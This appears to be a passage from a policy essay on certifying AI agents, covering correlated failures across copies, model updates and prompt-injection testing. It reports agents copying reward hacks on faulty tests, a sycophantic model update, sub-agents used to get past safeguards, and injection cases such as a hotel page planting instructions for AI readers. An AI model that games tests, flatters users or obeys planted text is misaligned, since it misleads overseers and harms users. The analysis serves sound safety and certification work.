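If an agent takes a destructive action in one task per million, an airline that gives it 1,000 tasks a day will see about one such failure every 1,000 days. A supplier whose agent handles 10 million tasks a day for many companies will see about ten a day at the same failure rate.

That may still be better than the alternative. If human staff made the same mistake once in 100,000 tasks, they would make 100 a day at that volume. But a certifier who cares about total harm has to know the volume before setting a failure rate. If F failures a day are tolerable at a volume of V tasks a day, the rate has to be below F/V. By the rule of three, the number of test tasks that the agent must complete without a failure is then

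n = 3V/F

At 10 million tasks a day, supporting a limit of one failure a day takes 30 million clean tasks (n), or three days' traffic. The 3 million clean tasks calculated earlier would support a limit of only ten failures a day.

### One defect, many copies

A complaints department can routinely handle ten mistakes spread over a day, but not thousands in one morning. Both patterns can produce the same daily average over time, so a certifier also needs to know how much the daily number varies.

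Suppose N copies each handle one task a day, and each fails with probability p. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two copies, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Each copy contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total. Each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of copies adds a covariance of rp(1 − p). The sum is

Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

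With 10,000 copies and p = 0.001, the mean is always ten failures a day, but the standard deviation grows quickly with r.

| Correlation r | Mean failures | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

Even r does not determine how bad the worst day will be. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model in which all copies share one outcome with probability r and otherwise act independently. If r is 0.01, about ten copies fail on most days, but all 10,000 fail on one day in 100,000. The same p and r also fit a very different pattern, with no failures on ten days out of eleven and about 110 on the eleventh. An airline could hire staff to deal with the second pattern, but under the first it might see nothing unusual for centuries before all the copies failed at once.

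A shared defect produces correlated failures only when something triggers it in many copies at once. Suppose every copy mishandles bookings that include a baby. If those bookings arrive at random, the failures are random too, and r is zero. But if a storm cancels every flight to one island and sends hundreds of families to the agent in an hour, many copies fail together. A certifier therefore has to look for common triggers as well as common defects, and a test set of unrelated requests won't contain those triggers.

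### How similar are the errors?

Researchers have mostly measured what happens when several copies or models face the same task. One measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs. It equals the correlation between two runs of the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports values from 0.30 to 0.77 for agents on the GAIA questions. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports 0.78 for an agent built on one of Anthropic's Sonnet models.

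These values are far above the 0.01 in the example, but most of the airline's copies work on different tasks at any moment. Suppose an outside event gives two randomly chosen copies the same task 1.3 per cent of the time, and their tasks are otherwise unrelated. With an intraclass correlation of 0.78, r is 0.013 × 0.78, or about 0.01. This fairly small overlap raises the standard deviation from 3 to 32.

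The same arithmetic applies to testing. At a correlation of 0.78 between runs of the same task, five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks provide only as much information as about 32 independent runs (130 / (1 + 4 × 0.78)).

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two copies of one model fail together. Two copies of a small model from Mistral worked one after the other on 6,000 tasks, and a program scored them against fixed rules. One copy failed on 39.4 per cent of the tasks and the other on 37.2 per cent. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6 per cent of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3 per cent. When at least one copy failed, both failed 90 per cent of the time. Some of the second copy's mistakes may have come from the first, but failures were also strongly associated in two other arrangements, where the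 copies never saw each other's output.

This makes it harder for an airline to catch wrong refunds by having a second copy check the first. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models the similar case of three agents that vote on an answer. If each agent fails independently on 1 per cent of tasks, at least two fail together on about 0.03 per cent. If half of each agent's failures have a shared cause, that rises to about 0.5 per cent, so adding two agents only halves the failure rate.

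Using a different model for the check should help, but only partly. When Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced one copy with another model, the association weakened but remained strong, and choosing a model from a different company did not reliably weaken it further. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. More accurate models made more similar errors, which suggests that progress won't remove the problem.

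*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2 per cent of a set of mathematics problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3 per cent. The 5.2 per cent amounts to only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But Chen proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often all the models in a group fail together, which is the difficulty with r in the airline example.

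People's mistakes are correlated too, but probably less strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. An airline that replaces 1,000 staff with 1,000 copies of an agent may therefore have fewer mistakes on average but more on its worst days.

All these measurements come from tasks that models often fail. Nobody knows whether one-in-a-million failures are as strongly correlated. Butler and Finelli objected to redundant programs because simultaneous failures are too rare to measure by testing, and the same objection applies here. Different models can also fail together because they rely on the same source. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) gives corrupted search indexes and shared tools as examples. If the airline's booking system shows the wrong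 fare, every agent that reads it will refund the wrong amount.

### When a whole robotaxi fleet fails

Robotaxis don't satisfy the independence premise either, because a whole fleet may run the same software. In July 2026 Waymo filed a recall with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and lists 100 per cent of them as having the defect. The defect could make a car drive at speed into a freeway construction zone, because the software either didn't recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

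On 19 April there were five such events in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Every car in the fleet had the defect, but it mattered only at certain kinds of roadworks.

Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area events. It began installing new software on 16 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. The main argument in favour of identical copies is that one repair fixes all of them, whereas nobody could retrain 3,871 human drivers in two weeks. Identical copies also make certification by type possible, since a test of one is evidence about the rest.

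A fleet can also fail by stopping. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites local reports that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. Police said nobody was hurt, according to Caixin Global (2026).

*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), attributes the stoppage of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan to a lost connection with the company's cloud servers, which made each car stop where it was. Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If Ifeng is right, each car did roughly what Level 4 certification requires when something breaks. A stop that is reasonably safe for one car can block a city's main roads when 100 cars stop at once. Ifeng also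 reports that a draft national standard would require cars to use their own onboard systems to handle a lost connection.

Fleets may also overload the people who support them. In December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a human to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many asked at once that a backlog delayed some responses, which added to the congestion.

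The airline agent has the same weakness, because at A.4 it passes difficult requests to staff. Suppose the copies handle 10,000 conversations an hour and the staff can deal with 120. On a normal day the copies pass on 1 per cent, or 100 an hour, and the staff keep up. If a storm raises the share to 10 per cent, the staff receive 1,000 an hour and fall behind by 880 every hour. The agent's level hasn't changed, but the staff can no longer provide all the help that the level depends on. For an airline this problem is worse than the delay in reviewing a single fast agent, since hiring enough people for the worst hour would leave most of them idle the rest of the time.

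### Agents that copy each other's mistakes

An agent that shares its work may make other agents more likely to act as it did, whereas a car that drives into roadworks doesn't make other cars more likely to do so. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each experiment had a design and analysis plan fixed in advance. Together they involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played.

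Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or stop and report the problem. Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and gave them a file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

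Agents in these teams might have cheated for other reasons, so Vaid ran a series of controls:

- One sentence in the team instructions explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Given this sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file did. Some of the cheating therefore came from the instructions and not from teammates.
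- Team size alone had almost no effect. With an empty file, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 in teams of 256 did.
- Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.
- In another experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway.

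The labels matter, then, but agents also seem to use a rejected cheat as a worked example. An operator who catches a bad action may therefore also have to remove the record of it from anything that other agents read.

For the largest test, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the round after the first cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent.

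The results don't show how often cheating would spread between agents in real work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. About 80 per cent of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so whether cheating spreads also depends on the task.

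There is some evidence that a cheat can start without a researcher planting it. In a Google DeepMind case study, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. According to the technology site tbreak, one agent found a flaw in the proof-checking program, and fake solutions to the remaining problems spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. Other agents noticed and complained.

For a certifier, the important comparison is between 7 and 94 per cent, because a test of lone agents would have missed most of the problem. The airline can avoid much of it by starting each copy fresh, without access to other copies' work. In one of Vaid's experiments, a new agent that received only its predecessor's notes cheated on 39 per cent of new problems, close to the 32 per cent for agents never exposed to a cheat. But if the airline lets copies look up how others settled similar claims, one wrongly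 approved refund could become a precedent. The certifier would then have to test groups of agents with the shared records they will use.

### Agents that start other agents

Waymo could restrict its whole fleet in a day because it owned every car and knew what software each one ran. A robotaxi takes time and money to build and needs a number plate, whereas a new copy of an agent starts in seconds and costs almost nothing. No public register lists the copies in operation, and a company that uses an open model can run as many as its computers allow without telling the developer.

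Agents can also start other agents. The office assistant might split trip planning among one agent for flights, one for hotels and one for meetings. If each agent started three more, for five generations, one request would produce 364 agents without anyone having chosen that number. Any defect in the first agent's instructions could reach all of them.

Dividing a task can also hide its purpose. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes a hacking group that split a cyber campaign among sub-agents to get past safeguards. Anderson argues that groups of agents often lack safety properties that each agent has by itself.

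Limits in ordinary code still work when thousands of copies run at once, if they apply to all copies combined. The airline's refund tool rejects any amount above $500, but 10,000 copies that each pay one wrong $500 refund would cost the airline $5 million. The tool could also add up refunds across all copies and pause when the day's total is unusually high. The scaffold can also cap the number of agents that one request may start, and give each new agent no more access than the agent that started it has.

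### A copy, a version, an operator or a volume?

Certifying each copy of an agent would make little sense. Inspectors check individual cars because their parts wear out, but a copy of the airline agent doesn't wear out and may exist for only a few minutes.

A certificate for a version is much better suited to defects that copies share. Recalls work in a similar way, and Waymo used the software on each vehicle to decide which ones to recall. For an agent, the version would have to include the scaffold, tools and permissions as well as the model. But the certificate would not cover who can stop the copies or how many there are.

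Someone has to be responsible for stopping the copies. For the airline agent, that should be the airline, which controls the tools and employs the staff who take over. This suggests certifying the operator too. Volume also needs a limit, because the expected number of failures and the load on staff grow with it. After the San Francisco power cut, the researchers Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman made a similar proposal for robotaxis, calling for further permits once a fleet passes a certain size, as Reuters reported in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025).

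An airline's certificate might therefore name one version, make the airline responsible for a switch that stops every copy, and allow up to 20,000 tasks a day. To exceed that limit, the airline would have to present its results and show that its staff could cope with a bad day. But 50 airlines using the same model within that limit could together run a million tasks a day. A defect in the model could affect every airline in the same hour, and each would see only its own failures.

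## How long does a certificate last when the model keeps changing?

A certificate that names one version covers the airline agent only while that version is running, and the airline may not know when it changes. Even if the airline's staff change nothing for months, another company can replace the model, move it to different hardware or change how it handles long conversations. Clean tasks from before such a change are evidence about an agent that differs slightly, and sometimes greatly, from the current one.

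### What can change

| Part | Example of a change | Who makes it | Can the airline see it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights (the learned numbers) | A retrained model under the same name | Model developer | Only if the developer announces it |
| System prompt | A new rule about refunds | Airline or agent supplier | Yes, if the airline wrote the prompt |
| Scaffold | Old messages drop out sooner | Airline or agent supplier | Yes, if the airline runs the scaffold |
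| Tools | The booking system lists fares in a new format | Airline or software vendor | Usually |
| Serving infrastructure | Requests go to different chips | Model developer or cloud company | No |
| Memory | The agent saves a note about a past claim | The agent | Yes, if the airline logs it |
| Websites | A partner airline rewrites its baggage page | Anyone | Only by checking the page |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that no company in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of the system. The developer knows its model's weaknesses but not how the airline uses it, and the airline may never hear about those weaknesses, probably because of commercial confidentiality.

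An agent that learns from its work can change without anyone updating it. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each lasting change a system makes to its own configuration as a repair with its own version number, which engineers then have to test. The airline avoids most of this problem if it starts each conversation with a fresh copy of the agent.

### Updates that passed the developers' tests

Researchers reported in 2023 that ChatGPT's answers to the same questions had changed within a few months. Developers have since published their own accounts of changes that went wrong. These accounts are more useful to a certifier because they explain the causes.

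In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update generally did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

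OpenAI didn't announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The rollout finished on a Friday. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same model name.

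Answers can also get worse while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that served its Claude models in August and September 2025:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load.
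- A wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
- A bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, sometimes made the software discard the likeliest next token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The routing error began on 5 August, and Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September. It affected less than 0.0004 per cent of requests on Google's cloud service. Two airlines with identical certificates could therefore have had agents that performed noticeably differently that month, depending on where they bought access.

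A fault in 0.8 per cent of requests can put an agent over the limit set by a certificate for rare failures. Suppose the airline agent takes a destructive action in one of every 1,000 tasks whose requests go to the wrong server. The rate from those tasks alone is 0.008 × 0.001, or eight destructive actions per million tasks overall. If the certificate allows one per million, the agent is at eight times the limit even if it never fails on the other 99.2 per cent.

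Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces 2026 complaints about the company's coding tool to three separate changes in the tool's scaffold.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
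| A new instruction told the model to keep its answers short | 16 April | 20 April |

Anthropic told users about the change in reasoning effort at the time. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug. The instruction passed weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests during the investigation revealed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation. Companies that called the models directly through the API saw no change, but the faults also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies use to build agents.

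Customers can detect such changes in their own records. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 of its session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, but the symptoms it describes closely match hers. An airline that keeps full logs could look for similar shifts, such as a rise in refunds per conversation.

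### How car makers update approved software

Cars change after approval too. Zastrow (2021), of the car maker Stellantis, explained that manufacturers intended to send new functions, such as driver assistance, to cars already on the road. *UN Regulation No 156*, in force since January 2021, is meant to keep the software on those cars in line with their type approval, which is a regulator's approval of a design. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) and guides to it set out roughly this procedure:

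1. The manufacturer shows an auditor that it can manage updates safely. It needs this certificate, which has an expiry date, before it can get type approval, as itemis' *UNECE R156* explains.
2. It gives the software that matters to an approval an identification number, which UL, a testing company, describes as a record of the approved configuration. Inspectors can read the software version through a standard port in the car.
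3. Before each update, it works out whether the approval file needs new entries, whether the old test results still cover the car, and whether any function that affects the approval will change.
4. It records the update's purpose, the systems affected, whether it asked for approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests.
5. It tells the owner what the update is for and what it changes, and afterwards whether it succeeded.

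Most of this would work for an agent. A certifier could audit the airline's procedures, and the airline could keep a record of every update. An identification number would be harder, because it would have to cover the prompt, scaffold, tools and model together. The airline can use software to compute a fingerprint of its own files, which changes if even one character changes. It can't do this for a model that runs on someone else's servers, so it has to rely on the developer to tell it whether the model has changed.

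Step 3 is the main obstacle. An engineer can often show that new navigation software leaves the braking code untouched, so the old braking tests still count. But retraining a model can change any of its behaviour, and no engineer can show that the part that handles refunds is unchanged. OpenAI's update went wrong because it combined changes that had each looked beneficial. If a certifier applied the car rule strictly, the old test results would no longer cover the agent's judgement after each retraining.

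### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes another approach to medical devices that use AI, letting a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its original application. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they may have. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need a new submission for each change in it. The guidance also explains which changes still need a new submission, according to Mondaq, a legal news site.

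The manufacturer of a program that detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from newer scanners. The manufacturer might promise to test each new version on the same 2,000 scans and to release it only if it misses no more bleeds than the old one. The assessment of effects might identify a risk that the program gets worse on images from older scanners, in which case the 2,000 scans would need to include enough of those images to detect this.

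An airline could write a plan of this kind for changes to its prompt and tools, and for adopting the developer's next model if that model passes a stated set of tests. But the maker of the scan program decides what to retrain and why. The airline receives a finished model, which may have abilities that did not exist when the certifier read the plan. Because the airline can describe its tests in advance but not the change they are meant to check, its plan would have to rely on tests much more than a device maker's does.

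### Pinning, notice, regression tests and rollback

Both schemes assume that the manufacturer decides when a product changes. An airline that rents its model has to get that control by contract.

It can start by pinning the version, which means asking for one fixed model by name instead of whichever is newest. OpenAI offers "snapshots" for this, and some older ones have a date in their names. But the only snapshot listed on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page has an undated name, which wouldn't distinguish a revised model from the original. Pinning also wouldn't have protected against Anthropic's server faults.

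Even under a fixed name, more than one model may answer requests. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, separate AI systems checked each request and passed those about cybersecurity, biology and some other topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests, and Anthropic told users when it did. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 at first gave worse answers for some machine-learning research without telling users. Anthropic soon changed this after protests. A certifier would have to test the airline agent with both models and require the developer to disclose every switch.

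Developers already give notice before they withdraw a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises six months for most models, three for specialised variants and perhaps only two weeks for previews, with less if safety or legal compliance requires it. These promises don't cover smaller changes. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's API reference on Apidog classes changes in behaviour between snapshots as compatible with existing software, and advises customers to pin a version and run their own tests.

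Sometimes a provider has no time to give notice before withdrawing a model. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 within weeks of its launch. On 30 June, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it announced that the US Department of Commerce had lifted export controls on the model and that it would start restoring access the next day. An airline that had pinned its agent to Fable 5 would have needed a second certified model or enough staff to take over the agent's work.

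Regression tests check whether something that used to work still does. The airline would run them after every known change, and also at regular intervals on the live service to detect changes that nobody had announced. Small declines take a surprising number of tasks to detect. To compare an old success rate p₁ with a new one p₂, a tester who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real change needs about this many independent tasks on each version:

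n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 80 to 77 per cent requires a sample size of about 2,900. A test using only the 26 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used would almost certainly miss it. Some tests are also becoming harder to repeat exactly, because requests to Anthropic's recent models fail if they try to adjust the random variation in the outputs.

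Rollback means returning to the last certified version. OpenAI did this in about a day, but it owned the model and still had the old version. The airline can restore its own prompt and scaffold in minutes, but it can return to an old model only while the developer keeps that model running, because requests to a retired model fail. A certificate could require the developer to keep the previous version available until the new one has passed its tests.

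### Can testing keep up?

Suppose the airline agent runs on Claude Fable 5, which was released on 9 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days after Fable 5.1.

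By the rule of three, the airline needs to run 3 million tasks without a destructive action to show that the agent takes at most one per million. At 10,000 tasks a day, this takes 300 days. If testing began on the day of release, it would end on 5 April 2027, long after both newer versions had appeared.

But a new release doesn't remove the old one. Anthropic lists 9 June 2027 as the earliest date it might retire Fable 5, so how long the certificate stays useful depends on that date and on how quickly the testing is done.

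| Tasks tested per day | Time for 3 million tasks | Time left before Fable 5's earliest retirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 300 days | 65 days |
| 100,000 | 30 days | 335 days |
| 720,000 | About 4 days | About 361 days |

The bottom row shows the earlier case of 1,000 copies working in parallel on a simulated booking system. So testing can keep up with yearly model retirements if the simulator is realistic enough and a program can check the results. If people have to check them, even 10,000 results a day is optimistic. A failure also means a repair and a longer test, as Littlewood and Wright showed.

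Fully testing every release would be expensive. At ten cents a task, full tests of all three Fable versions would have cost $900,000 in five months. Other models change even faster. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, according to headlines in *Last Week in AI #345* (2026). An airline with a certificate would have to skip most releases and use an older model than its uncertified competitors use.

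### Updates that repair faults

Skipping releases is also a safety risk, because some updates fix faults. A rule against changing certified versions would have prevented Waymo from fixing its cars' construction-zone fault. Cars now receive updates over the air, so physical machines no longer clearly have the advantage of a stable version.

This is a good argument against freezing versions, but it doesn't justify accepting every update untested. The changes that went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic were all meant as improvements. A newer version can even fall short of its own developer's standard. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

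A certifier could treat repairs differently depending on how easy they are to check. The airline might be allowed to lower its refund limit, remove a tool or restore the last certified version immediately and report the change afterwards, but it would have to wait for test results before using a new model.

How much retesting an agent needs after a model change depends on what its certificate claims. The airline's refund tool rejects any amount above $500 whichever model calls it, so the evidence for that limit still holds when the model changes. But the airline has to test again whether the agent picks the right booking when a passenger has two, because that depends on the model's judgement. The airline can reduce the retesting by enforcing more of its safety requirements in ordinary code.

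## Can a certificate hold when attackers write the inputs?

Even testing the current version relies on the assumption that conditions won't change in response to the result. Rain won't, but some people stand to make money by finding a request that the airline's agent handles wrongly.

### Instructions inside ordinary text

One way to exploit an agent is prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads to make it follow an outsider's instructions. Suppose a passenger asks the airline agent to move her flight to the day her hotel stay ends, and attaches the hotel's confirmation. At the bottom of the confirmation, the hotel has added a line asking any AI assistant that reads it to recommend the hotel's breakfast. The agent moves the flight correctly, but it also tells the passenger that the breakfast is excellent.

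This does no harm, but a hotel that the airline has never dealt with has chosen part of the agent's reply. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious case, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

The model is vulnerable to this because the scaffold gives it the airline's instructions, the passenger's message and the hotel's page as one sequence of tokens. Markers can show where each part begins, and developers train models to prioritize the airline's instructions. But this training only produces a tendency, and nothing in the model enforces it.

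SQL injection is a similar weakness in databases, in which someone types a command into a form field meant for a name. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that language models have no such separation, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable, and advises organisations to manage it as a lasting risk. A language model may be unsuitable for systems where that risk is unacceptable.

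Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* calls the problem unsolvable at one point, but later says more cautiously that nobody knows whether an immune model is possible. The essay compares models with fast-food workers, who wouldn't empty the till if a customer slipped the request into an order. But people aren't immune either, and the essay recalls a caller who posed as a police officer and persuaded restaurant managers to strip-search their staff, though this took a long phone call with each manager.

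### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

The clean tasks used to certify an agent follow the operational profile, so they measure how often the agent fails on the requests that passengers normally make. An attacker can send a different mix. Suppose one ordinary request in ten million contains a wording that always produces an undeserved refund. A test of 3 million ordinary tasks has a 74 per cent chance of missing it, and for ordinary passengers the agent is about as safe as the test suggests. Someone who discovers the wording can use it every time, making the agent's failure rate on that person's requests 100 per cent.

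An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When p is 1 per cent, ten attempts succeed at least once with probability 9.6 per cent, and 100 attempts with probability 63 per cent:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Anthropic reports success rates both per attempt and per scenario in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. In a coding test, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56 per cent of all attempts succeeded. The attacker succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios, compared with the roughly 27 expected if the attempts had been independent and the scenarios equally hard.

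The same pattern was clearer in a second test, in which the agent worked through a graphical screen. The attacker succeeded in 0.54 per cent of all attempts, but every success came in a single scenario out of 14, where about 15 of the 200 attempts worked. A certifier who saw only the average would miss this concentrated weakness, which is more useful to an attacker than a slight weakness in every scenario.

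### Current test results

The most widely used test comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan designed with AI developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the competition, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model resisted them all (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

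Developers now test new models by replaying attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. Anthropic estimates that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases when the model has no external safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. Newer models may do better.

The two companies' figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic used 1,130 recorded attacks and OpenAI used 1,810. The figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's report and 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's. The choice of attacks probably explains much of that gap, although the set-ups may have differed in other ways.

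Recorded attacks also don't adapt to the model they are used on. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested attackers that do. They wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent has tools for two unrelated kinds of work, such as arranging tutoring and recording health data. In that example, the user asks for tutoring, and the attacker tries to make the agent call a particular health tool. Sixteen AI agents worked together as the attacker, making up to 320 attempts per scenario.

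| Test | Model | Safeguards outside the model | Attempts per scenario | Attacker succeeded at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded attacks, Anthropic's set | Claude Opus 5 | Off | 15 | 2.0% |
| Recorded attacks, OpenAI's set | GPT-6 Astra | On | 15 | 8.5% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 5 | Off | 200 | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding | Claude Opus 5 | On | 200 | 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Web browsing | Claude Opus 5 | Off | 10 | 11 of 129 scenarios |
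| Web browsing | Claude Opus 5 | On | 10 | 0 of 129 scenarios |
| Unrelated tool calls | Gemini 4 Argon | Off | 150 | 13 of 100 scenarios |
| Unrelated tool calls | Gemini 4 Argon | Off | 320 | 34 of 100 scenarios |

The Opus 5 results in the table are for the model with extended reasoning. In the browsing test, one safeguard checked incoming text and another checked outgoing actions, and together they stopped every attack in all 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, this gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 2.3 per cent on the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed. The bound applies only to similar scenarios and to attackers no better than the professionals who wrote these attacks.

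Some of the tests are harsher than real use. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. The unwanted tool calls in the DeepMind scenarios were harmless, and a model that made them might have refused an obviously malicious one. The coding test may instead understate the risk, because the attacker had practised on earlier models and not on Opus 5.

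Models are quickly getting better at resisting attacks. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attacker making 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical environment had a 78.6 per cent chance of success, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. Five months later, in a similar Anthropic test of Opus 5, the attacker succeeded in one scenario in 14, with or without safeguards.

### Better attackers, same agent

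The most troubling result for a certifier comes from Kurakin and colleagues, who changed only the attacker. Three weaker Gemini models, each given 150 attempts per scenario, failed to break Gemini 4 Argon in any of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against itself in 13. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted the weakest of these attackers in 79 per cent of scenarios and the strongest in 31 per cent.

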